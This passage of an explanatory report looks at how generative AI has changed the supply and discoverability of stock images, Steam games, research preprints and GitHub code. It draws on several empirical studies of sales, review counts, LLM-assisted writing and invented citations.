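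The researchers treated each of 1,841 search terms, such as "road rage", as a separate market. Of these, 395 were for brands. They measured the change in production and sales in the markets open to AI, then subtracted the change in the brand markets. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. But if some artists moved from the open markets to the brand markets, the method would exaggerate the losses in the open ones.

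To measure quality, they trained a model to predict from an image alone whether it would sell, using images from before the change. Given a sold and an unsold image, the model identified the sold one about 72% of the time. Unlike a count of ratings, this measure can give a high score to an image nobody has seen. But because the model learned from past sales, its scores also reflect whatever the platform's search results had favoured.

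Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Total sales grew, so buyers evidently found images they wanted, but production grew faster, so the average image became less likely to sell. The small rise in quality among images made without AI suggests that weaker artists left. AI-generated images were heavily concentrated in similar types, which may limit what they add for buyers. The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's 2025 version reported a 39% rise in total sales, less than half the newer figure.

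### Why displacement differed

The studies define displacement differently. Reimers and Waldfogel counted all books by established authors, including any they wrote with AI. Goldberg and Lam counted images made without AI and artists who did not use it, so an artist who switched completely to AI would drop out of the count without leaving the market. Some of the gap between the two results may therefore come from artists switching to AI.

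Images are also easier to replace than novels. A journalist who needs a picture of road rage can use any that fits, and every image costs the same. Novel readers often follow an author or a series, and may not accept a book by someone else as a substitute. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports a similar difference on Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent AI image generator, illustrators who had not adopted AI as a main tool posted much less, and their work drew fewer bookmarks. The launch affected comic artists less, which the researchers attribute to the need for a consistent style across panels.

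AI also competed more successfully in images than in books. If the changes in the table all apply to the same starting level, AI images accounted for roughly 60% of sales on the stock platform. Among recent genre-fiction books, those with substantial AI text had reached about 20%. Genre fiction may resemble stock images more than most books do, because its readers return for familiar kinds of story. This could explain why signs of lost income appeared there first.

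Output can also rise for a time while income falls, because authors may respond to lower earnings per book by publishing more, and AI makes that easier. Established authors were still increasing their output when Reimers and Waldfogel's data ended in December 2025, but some may stop if their earnings keep falling.

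## Games on Steam

Steam's surge came later than the one in ebooks and was still speeding up at the end of 2026. Developers released 30,527 games between January and 5 December, 44% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026). November alone brought 5,253, more than all of 2016, and 53% of them disclosed the use of generative AI, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). These counts come from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's catalogue, as do the yearly totals in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*:

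| Year | New games | Disclosing AI | Not disclosing AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 16,194 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 16,493 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 17,243 | 42% |

This section uses a game's popularity, measured by its number of reviews or estimated revenue, as a proxy for its quality. Both measures mix quality with success, as rating counts do for books.

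### How players find a new game

Valve charges $100 to list a game and checks each one before release, but not for quality. Developers usually put up a store page well before launch so that players can add the game to their wishlists. Steam notifies those players when the game comes out or goes on discount, according to Steamworks Documentation's *Wishlists*. A developer with thousands of wishlists therefore has an audience on the first day.

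A game without a following depends more on the New Releases Queue, described in Steamworks Documentation's *Visibility on Steam*. When a player opens the queue, Steam fills it from a pool of all new games, starting with those that have had the fewest views and leaving out types the player has filtered. Valve uses views from the queue as a baseline for measuring customers' interest. These views correspond to the constant a in the cumulative advantage formula, because a game gets them regardless of its sales.

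After that, exposure depends mainly on whether people buy and play the game. Valve ignores the share of store-page visitors who buy the game, and ignores its review score as long as at least 40% of reviews are positive. A game that 45% of reviewers like and one that 95% like can get the same exposure if they sell equally well.

Baseline exposure partly makes up for the fact that ranking by sales ignores the share of visitors who buy, which may look like the weakness that ranking by response was designed to fix. If two games each appear to 25,000 people and one sells 50 copies while the other sells 200, both methods rank them in the same order. The methods differ when one game also sells to fans who came from outside Steam.

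Valve uses Steam's front page to promote games that customers have already shown interest in, and sells no advertising there, according to Steamworks Documentation's *Features And Tools, Marketing*. How To Market A Game (2023), a blog by the games marketer Chris Zukowski, summarises a talk in which Valve explained that games get into the front page's "Featured & Recommended" section by making a lot of money. Even a successful game can drop off the "New and Trending" list quickly if many other popular games come out at the same time. Games that hardly sell never get onto that list, so they can't push other games off it.

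Valve spreads some of its promotion more widely. *What Steam's 2026 biz update tells us about the ecosystem* (Carless, 2026) reports that Valve gave 1,500 games a Daily Deal, a one-day discount with prominent placement, in 2025, and that 69% of them had never had one before. Valve's staff said they had decided against becoming "tastemakers" who picked the games themselves.

Zukowski also surveyed 75 games to estimate how much initial exposure Steam gives each one. He found that games with high, middling and fairly low earnings all got about 25,000 impressions in their first two days, according to Aftermath's *Steam Users Worry Good Next Fest Games Are Being Crowded Out*. Steam then showed the good sellers more and the others less. Games with very few wishlists before launch did not get the initial 25,000 impressions. In early 2025, Zukowski was therefore not worried about a flood of AI games,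 because he thought someone who makes a game a day has no time to collect wishlists.

Valve, by contrast, says in its documentation that wishlists mostly don't affect a game's visibility. Both accounts may be right, because Zukowski studied the Discovery Queue, which recommends games of any age, while Valve's baseline comes from the New Releases Queue. If Steam does hold back games with few wishlists, it protects other developers from the flood of new games, but it selects for marketing rather than quality, so an excellent game by a newcomer with no following would be held back just as a scammer's would.

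Without such a filter, weak games that nobody buys can still take views from good ones. November's releases were about three times the monthly average for 2025. If players opened the New Releases Queue as often as before, each new game would get about a third as many views from it.

The same problem affects Steam Next Fest, a regular showcase of free demos for upcoming games. Since late 2024, Steam has shown players a more random selection for the first two or three days and personalised picks afterwards. The festival grew from over 1,000 games in early 2025 to over 7,000 in October 2026, according to GamesRadar+'s *This Steam Next Fest has over 7,000 games so far*. A player who tries ten demos now sees a much smaller share of the games. Some developers have become reluctant to share demos because they fear others will quickly clone them, according to PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an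 AI slop and cloning problem*. Developers who withhold demos lose a chance to collect wishlists.

Valve cancelled the February 2027 Steam Next Fest, explaining that a "substantial increase" in games and related content had caused "significant delays in our review process" (Plunkett, 2026, *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*). Reviews were taking 12 days, according to *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026). Steam accepts almost every game, but it can still run short of staff time to review them.

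### A census of three years of releases

*Three years of AI on Steam*, by the independent analyst fragwyz, covers all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. For each game, it gives estimated revenue and whether the store page disclosed AI-generated content. Over the period, monthly releases with a disclosure rose from about 13 to 530, while those without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320.

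AI-disclosing games account for 64% of the growth between those figures. With other start and end dates, the share ranges from 60% to 90%. Some of the increase comes from relabelling, because 22% of the AI games with significant revenue added the disclosure after release. Many of them did so around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its disclosure rule.

Steam doesn't publish sales, so fragwyz estimated them from reviews, assuming 30 copies sold for each review and multiplying by the list price. A $10 game with 100 reviews would have sold about 3,000 copies and earned $30,000. On these estimates, revenue was extremely concentrated:

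- The top 1% of games took about 94% of all revenue.
- The top ten games took about 62%.
- About 28% of games had no reviews at all.
- Among games with at least one review, the median earned about $300.

The estimates ignore discounts, regional prices and Valve's 30% cut, and fragwyz considers them accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also assign no revenue to free games that earn money from in-game purchases. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the main finding still holds, because a moderate error in the assumed number of copies sold per review could not explain a gap between $300 and many millions.

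fragwyz compared games with and without disclosed AI use that launched in the same month, so that older games had no advantage. Games that disclosed AI use were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, and this ratio did not improve in two years. Their share of all copies sold still grew, from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026, because there were more of them. The share varied so much because, in a typical quarter, the two most successful of these games earned about half to three-quarters of the group's revenue.

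The 55% ratio doesn't measure how good the games are. Some players avoid games that disclose AI, and an analysis by the firm Game Oracle, reported by PC Gamer, estimates that this stigma can cut a game's number of reviews by around 53%, which could account for the whole gap. The effect appeared in games with high potential but not in low-quality ones. Zukowski estimates that a developer can get about 150 reviews through good marketing alone, so a threshold of 100 reviews may partly measure promotional effort.

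The AI group is also very mixed. It includes *Arc Raiders*, a major hit, and *Android Who Dreams of Stars*, which uses AI for its "artwork, sound, story, localization, and store assets", according to PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*. When fragwyz compared 138 AI-disclosing games that had at least 1,000 reviews with 400 that had flopped, the successful ones were three times as likely to use AI for voices (24% against 8%) and for translation (18% against 6%). This may reflect their developers' ambitions and budgets more than which uses of AI work best.

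Games without a disclosure may have used AI too. Under the current rule, developers must disclose AI-generated content that ships with a game, but not AI tools used during development, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026). A game whose code was written entirely by AI can therefore count as "non-AI". Releases without a disclosure rose in autumn 2026, reaching 2,463 in November, compared with an average of about 1,370 a month in 2025. A sudden boom in traditional development seems unlikely, so many of the additional games probably involved AI coding tools or undisclosed AI content.

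### Whether good games still get through

A low success rate for AI games does not show what happens to everyone else. Zukowski's yearly counts are more useful for this, because he makes them every January, so each year's games have had about the same time to collect reviews. How To Market A Game (2026) gives the results:

| Year of release | New games | Reached 1,000 reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
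| 2022 | 12,304 | 337 | 2.7% |
| 2023 | 13,834 | 354 | 2.6% |
| 2024 | 18,239 | 445 | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 20,282 | 608 | 3.0% |

These figures include games that disclosed AI use, which reached 100 reviews at 55% of the rate of other games. If the same ratio held for 1,000 reviews, a rough estimate is that the share of other games reaching 1,000 reviews rose from about 2.6% in 2024 to 3.3% in 2025, and the number that did so rose from about 410 to 530.

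The number of successful non-AI games is better evidence than their success rate. If developers of weak games switched to AI, the non-AI success rate would rise even if good games had become no easier to find, but the switch could not increase the number of non-AI successes. A growing audience explains part of the increase in that number. Valve says that peak usage of Steam has roughly doubled in five years, or about 15% a year, but the estimated number of non-AI successes grew by more than a quarter.

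Revenue figures point the same way. At a conference in March 2026, Valve reported that 5,863 games had earned more than $100,000 on Steam in 2025, up from around 3,000 in 2020, according to Game World Observer (2026). Developers objected that this included games released in any year. Carless, who runs GameDiscoverCo, a company that analyses how players find games, used its data to estimate how many were new:

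| Earned in year of release | New games of 2024 | New games of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100,000 | about 1,300 (7%) | about 1,700 (8.5%) |
| More than $500,000 | about 460 (2.5%) | about 600 (3%) |

By this estimate, 71% of the games that earned more than $100,000 in 2025 came out in earlier years. Carless notes that Steam's algorithm has no significant bias towards new or old games. A new game therefore competes with every good game still on sale as well as that month's releases, and this competition would keep growing even without AI games.

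80 Level reports that 6.2% of 2025's releases passed 500 reviews, compared with 7.2% of 2024's. Those percentages imply that the number of such games fell from about 1,300 to 1,200, which is hard to reconcile with a 37% rise in the number of games with more than 1,000 reviews. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 games had an extra year to collect reviews.

The overall rise also hides differences between genres. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of games reaching 1,000 reviews rose from 1.8% to 3.2% in horror but fell from 2.7% to 0.5% in city building. Only two city builders reached that mark in 2025, so chance could explain much of the fall. The gaps between genres are more reliable than these yearly changes. About 21% of open-world survival games with crafting reached 1,000 reviews, compared with 0.3% of puzzle games. There were 4,022 puzzle games, so the developer of a good one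 has far more rivals, with or without AI.

Small teams could still produce enormous hits. The three best-selling new games of 2025 were R.E.P.O., PEAK and Schedule I, which together sold 42 million copies at under $20 each, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*. PEAK came from two established studios, but a solo developer or a very small team made Schedule I. Carless also mentions Buggos 2 and Monster Care Simulator, each made by one or two people, among the games that earned more than $100,000 that year. These cases show that Steam was still open to small developers in 2025 despite the flood of new games, but they don't show how many equally good games failed.

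*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* also compares player reviews of 86 games that disclose AI use with reviews of 54 other games. The median share of positive reviews was 85.9% for the AI games and 97.8% for the others. This gap is not good evidence that AI games are worse, because the paper acknowledges that its comparison group was favourably selected, and every game in that group scored above 80%. Both groups also came from a study that chose games partly because they had many reviews, so the comparison covers only games that players had already found. Both authors co-founded companies in the field, and one of those companies runs the AI planning tool that the paper studies.

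The paper also suggested that the surge might be levelling off, because independent releases in the first half of 2026 ran below the 2025 pace. But releases reached record levels that autumn. The success rates end with 2025, when Steam was adding about 1,800 games a month, so they don't show how games fared as that number almost tripled by November 2026.

Only early figures on players are available for November. Of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched that month, 83% never had more than ten people playing at once, according to the research firm Alinea Analytics, quoted by GamesRadar+. These launches took very little playing time away from other games, but they could still have taken views in the queue and staff time in Valve's review process.

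### Which questions the Steam data answer

The Steam data are clearest about the kth-best game, here the game ranked kth by number of reviews. The 445th most-reviewed new game of 2024 had about 1,000 reviews, as did the 608th of 2025. Players who looked that far down the list could choose from more games that had attracted other players, and the growth of Steam's audience explains only part of the improvement.

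Games that disclose AI use reach 100 reviews less often than others, and their growing share of releases pulls the average success rate down. The rate still rose in 2025 because other games did better. None of these studies had independent players test a random sample of releases, so it is unknown whether average quality fell.

The most important question is whether a good game still has the same chance of being found. It remains open because nobody knows how many good games there are. Suppose every game that got 1,000 reviews deserved them. Of the games released in 2024, 445 got that many, so if 600 deserved to, each deserving game had a 74% chance. In 2025, 608 games did, which means the chance rose to 87% if 700 deserved to, but fell to 61% if 1,000 did.

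The less favourable case is worth taking seriously because, according to Carless, a game that would have counted as decent in 2017 can now sell fewer than 1,000 copies. He also thinks the gap between professional and amateur games has narrowed. Aftermath reported in early 2025 that the number of good, carefully made games was a bigger problem for developers than AI slop. If so, good games may be taking sales from one another, which hurts their developers but leaves players with plenty to choose from.

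The data show that Steam relies heavily on early sales as a signal, but not how well early sales predict quality. Valve could test this directly because it controls the queue. It could give a random sample of new games with few wishlists the 25,000 impressions that better-promoted games receive, and count how many sell well. The more that do, the more good games the existing filter is missing.

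## Research preprints

Sales give an early sign of what players think of a new Steam game, but a research paper may take years to collect citations. Editors and readers therefore first judge a paper by other signals, such as how well it reads, who wrote it and what it cites. LLMs can now produce the prose and the list of references. The studies below mostly measure a paper's quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference later published it, or by reviewers' scores.

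arXiv, the main preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. October 2026 brought a record 42,152 even though arXiv had just capped submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

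The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, or more than one ticket for every five papers. The moderators are volunteers who check that a paper meets basic scholarly standards but do not referee it. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also reports increases in papers of narrow scope, sets of papers sliced from a single study, and dense papers written by AI.

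### Papers written with LLMs

Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how much LLMs add to scientists' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities), and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

To detect LLM use, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. If a word is ten times as common in the rewritten abstracts, for example, finding it in a new abstract is some evidence that an LLM helped write it. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted when the combined evidence from its words passed a threshold.

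One study dated each author's adoption of LLMs from their first abstract that showed signs of LLM use, then compared changes in their monthly output with those of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. The comparison covered 168,553 authors and excluded the core AI fields, which were already growing quickly. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were generally larger for authors who probably write in a second language. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

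These figures may overstate the effect of LLMs. The more papers an author posts, the more chances the detector has to flag an abstract, so adoption dates tend to fall in productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The gains varied with the detection method and threshold but remained positive throughout.

### The reversal of complex prose

The researchers then tested whether complex writing still goes with good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

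206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34, while a harder text with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher scores meant more complex prose. The formula uses only sentence and word length, so it does not measure whether a technical sentence is precise or padded.

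For each preprint posted since the start of 2023, the researchers checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Among papers written without LLMs, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, as earlier research had also found, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to be. This reversal appeared on all three servers, and also when the researchers measured syllables per word, certain grammatical constructions or promotional language instead.

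Many good preprints from 2023 and 2024 had not had time to pass peer review by June 2024. The researchers controlled for each paper's month and field, and they also ran a test that did not depend on publication delays, using reviews from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public, including those of rejected papers. Among the 7,243 papers submitted to its 2024 conference, complex prose was associated with higher reviewer scores for papers written without an LLM and lower scores for LLM-assisted papers.

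Some invented publication rates show what this does to an editor who relies on prose:

| | Complex prose | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Written without an LLM | 60% | 50% |
| Written with an LLM | 40% | 50% |

Suppose LLMs helped to write half of the complex papers and a quarter of the plain ones. Then 50% of each kind deserve publication, so an editor who can't tell which authors used an LLM learns nothing about a paper's merit from how complex its prose is. An editor who can tell still learns something, but has to treat complex prose as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other.

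Spence's model can explain why complex prose would stop indicating better research, but not why it would start to indicate worse research. Kusumegi and colleagues think complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak research. Alternatively, careful authors may edit an LLM's draft into plainer English, which would make complex prose in LLM-assisted papers a sign of carelessness. The detector almost certainly misses heavily edited papers, so the study's LLM-assisted papers are disproportionately ones whose authors edited little.

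A third explanation is that reviewers may recognise machine-written prose, dislike it, and reject papers partly for that reason. That would be less alarming for science but worse for the authors, because the rejected papers could be as good as the others. The ICLR data cannot rule this out, since its scores also come from reviewers. A better test would measure quality without showing anyone the prose, for example by checking whether the results replicate.

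### Newer and contrary evidence

Kusumegi and colleagues stress that they have not shown cause and effect. They applied their detector only to abstracts, and it cannot identify which co-author used an LLM. Their data also end in June 2024, before reasoning models and tools for long literature searches. Newer models may improve authors' research as well as their prose.

Evidence from the management journal *Organization Science* covers a later period. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the journal have risen by 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text. Editors rejected most of the AI-written papers without sending them to referees, and rarely invited authors to revise and resubmit. The journal's AI task force concludes in *More Versus Better* (2026) that LLMs and the pressure to publish are together producing more rather than better research.

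This supports the view that AI-written submissions are weaker on average, at least in the opinion of one journal's editors. It does not confirm the reversal, which is about differences among AI-written papers and still needs to be tested on papers written with newer models.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from 69,209 health informatics articles, suggesting that LLM-assisted writing is "not simply a marker of lower-quality" research. However, journals had already accepted these articles. If editors reject the weakest LLM-assisted papers, as those at *Organization Science* do, the published ones should look much more like other articles. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that editors' screening still helps.

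### Reading more widely

LLMs may also help readers find papers they would otherwise miss. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, including which search engine had sent each reader. They compared what Bing users read before and after Microsoft added an LLM-based chatbot to the search engine in February 2023, using Google users as a control group.

After the change, people who arrived through Bing opened books 26% more often. The papers they read were 0.18 years newer at the median and had fewer citations. Authors' references changed in a similar way after they began writing with LLMs. They cited 12% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations.

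The direction of these changes matters more than their size. A search tool that matches papers to a question by content can direct more attention to papers without a record (the constant a in the cumulative advantage formula), because a paper with no citations may still contain the answer. The effect on references was small and uneven, though. The works cited in arXiv preprints had 4.3% fewer citations, compared with 0.8% fewer for bioRxiv, and the drop for SSRN was small enough to be due to chance.

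Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, told AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team had studied only citations they could confirm as real, so the analysis also left out an important group, the citations they could not confirm.

### What happens when a field gets crowded

Scientific fields were growing long before LLMs. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how growth affects new ideas. They expected it to hurt new ideas in two ways. First, overloaded readers understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors stay close to famous work and keep citing it. Second, when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete for attention, and none gets enough to become known across the field.

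In electrical and electronic engineering, citations shifted towards the leading papers as the field grew:

| Papers published a year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The leading papers also kept their places longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Larger citation counts alone would explain some of this difference, because a handful of citations can reorder the top 50 in a small field but has less effect when the leading papers have many more.

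Other results are harder to explain that way. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year. New papers in these fields were also less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the papers that reached the top 0.1% took a median of nine years, which fits with readers gradually finding them through other papers' references. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, the median was less than a year.

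The researchers also used a measure of disruption, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the older work it builds on. About 49% of papers had a positive score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans describe a rival explanation, that fields settle down as they age. A young field might explore many directions until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. Its famous papers would then stay on top because they deserve to, and the field would grow because of their success. Chu and Evans cannot rule this out, but they found that field size had an effect beyond that of time. Experienced scholars also cited famous papers more often when their field was publishing more, so the pattern is not just a habit of newcomers.

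This suggests that new papers have a harder time getting attention in a crowded field, whatever their quality. It doesn't establish that good papers went unread, because citations measure attention rather than quality. Growth caused by LLMs could be harder on new papers than earlier growth was. Much of the earlier growth presumably came from more scientists joining a field, and those scientists also read and cited papers. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, which adds papers without adding readers.

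### Does AI narrow research?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) appears at first to contradict the finding that LLMs broaden what scientists read. The study covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as research that used AI.

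In one preprint, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The researchers measured this range by placing every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then calculating how wide an area a random batch of papers covered. They also found that AI use was concentrated on topics with plenty of data, which may explain the narrowing.

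Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's results. Citations were distributed more unequally among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for non-AI papers.

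The two studies are compatible because they define AI use differently. Only Hao and colleagues would count a biologist who predicts protein structures with a neural network and writes up the results unaided, and only Kusumegi and colleagues would count a chemist who does traditional experiments and asks ChatGPT to polish the abstract. Most of the AI methods that Hao and colleagues studied were older than LLMs, although their early results for the LLM period point the same way. They also left out computer science and mathematics, which make up much of arXiv.

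The studies also measured different outcomes, one the range of topics that papers cover and the other the age and fame of the works they cite. A scientist can cite little-known papers while working on the same popular problem as everyone else. If both results hold for today's tools, obscure papers on popular topics may become easier to find, while fewer people work on topics with little data.

### References to papers that do not exist

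LLMs sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. An invented reference in a paper is evidence that nobody checked that part of the work.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references, removed references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining unmatched titles on Google Scholar. Even before LLMs, a small and steady share of references had no match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase above that level as invented.

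By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The rate was higher in fields where LLM-assisted writing was more common and in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of it.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found a similar trend but far fewer cases. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the Lancet study found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in early 2026. It identified 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

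The studies cover similar numbers of papers, so most of this gap must come from their methods. The *Lancet* study counted only references it identified as fabricated, so it could have missed many. An estimate based on the rise in unmatched references may include some that are real but hard to find. The steep increase in fabricated references is therefore much better established than how common they are.

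Smaller studies also found sharp increases in invented references in peer-reviewed work. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references by hand in computing education research. At the one conference where it could compare full years, invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

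The studies differ on whether fabricated references are spread across many papers or concentrated in a few bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers with at most a tenth of their references unmatched. On arXiv, the share of such papers rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about AI, found 13 fabricated references in four papers, 11 of them in just two.

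The results are closer than they seem. The lowest group used by Zhao and colleagues includes a paper with six invented references out of 60, which is bad by most standards. The audit is also small, and software can easily miss invented references. The audit's first version failed to extract any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the real references in papers suspected of containing invented ones with references in similar papers. The real references leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that LLM users cite less famous work. Both results can be true because the studies used different methods. The earlier study followed authors before and after they adopted LLMs and measured how often others had cited each work they referenced. The later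 one compared different papers and measured how prominent the cited authors were. A reference to a famous scientist's newest paper would count towards both results, because the paper has few citations but its author is prominent. People who accept references without checking them may also get different suggestions from an LLM than people who use it to search.

### Which signals still work

Complex prose has lost most of its value as a sign of quality for an editor who cannot tell who used an LLM. A long publication list used to be hard to build without experience, but it is now also a weaker sign of an author's experience or care. Zhao and colleagues found that before 2023, senior authors whose arXiv papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers than senior authors on comparable papers, but that this gap had closed by 2025.

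An invented reference is still a useful warning. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, 2.2% of references were invented by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in those they accepted. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so this suggests that invented references tend to occur alongside other faults. Even so, 78.8% of invented references were in accepted manuscripts, because moderators reject so little. The 4.5-fold difference and the 78.8% share together imply that rejected manuscripts held only about 6% of all references.

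Invented references are a warning sign, but a clean reference list doesn't show that a paper is sound, because it is easy to produce. Software can find nonexistent titles, and authors have a strong reason to use it now that arXiv can suspend them for a year over unchecked LLM output (CERN Courier, 2026). An author can then delete the invented references without reading the real ones. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it is much harder, and Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented titles.

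Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is still some evidence of a paper's quality, but it does not guarantee that anyone checked the details. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85% of the suspect references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by citation impact had markedly fewer invented references and those in the bottom tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear pattern in between. A journal's rank is therefore little help in judging the middle group, which publishes most papers.

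Citations remain hard for one author to produce in bulk, but they come too late to help anyone choose among this month's 40,000 submissions. In crowded fields, they also favour papers that are already famous. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and university, which would undo much of what LLMs have done for outsiders. The signals that have held up best require experts to examine the research itself, including its data, methods and reasoning, and the supply of expert time has not doubled in two years.

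## Code and apps

Good software should be easier to surface than good research, because a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. But tests cover only part of what makes software worth having, so people still have to judge the rest.

The measure of code quality here is whether reviewers accept a change and whether anyone later has to undo it. For apps, the measure is how much people use them, which again mixes quality with success.

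### From a line of code to a user

Programmers save their work in small batches called *commits*. On GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, a programmer can offer one or more commits to a project in a *pull request*. Automated tests run, and a maintainer reads the code and either merges it or closes the request. Every so often, the project packages its code as a numbered *release* for people to install.

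| Step | Decision | Signals available |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Is it worth reading? | Test results, the description, the contributor's record |
| Review | Should the project adopt it? | The code itself, the contributor's answers to questions |
| Release | Is the software ready? | Wider tests, reports from early users |
| Use | Is it worth installing? | Stars (public bookmarks on GitHub), downloads, ratings |

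A passing test shows that the code does what the test checks, but not that the project needs the change or that anybody will fix it when it breaks. With AI tools, a contributor who barely understands the project can now also supply the tests and a polished description.

Reviewers say they look for signals that are harder to produce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Most did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence of checking beyond the automated tests, and a contributor who answered questions and would look after the code. Reviewers can confirm that a contributor will do both only by starting a conversation, which takes time.

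### More code, but few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They used Microsoft's records and traces in public code to date each developer's first use of an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The year's gap made the comparison developers less likely to be using AI tools privately.

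The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The next generation, coding agents, edits files while the developer watches, and the latest agents work alone and return a finished pull request. The effects below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete only | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +1,630% |
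| Files changed | +51% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +150% |
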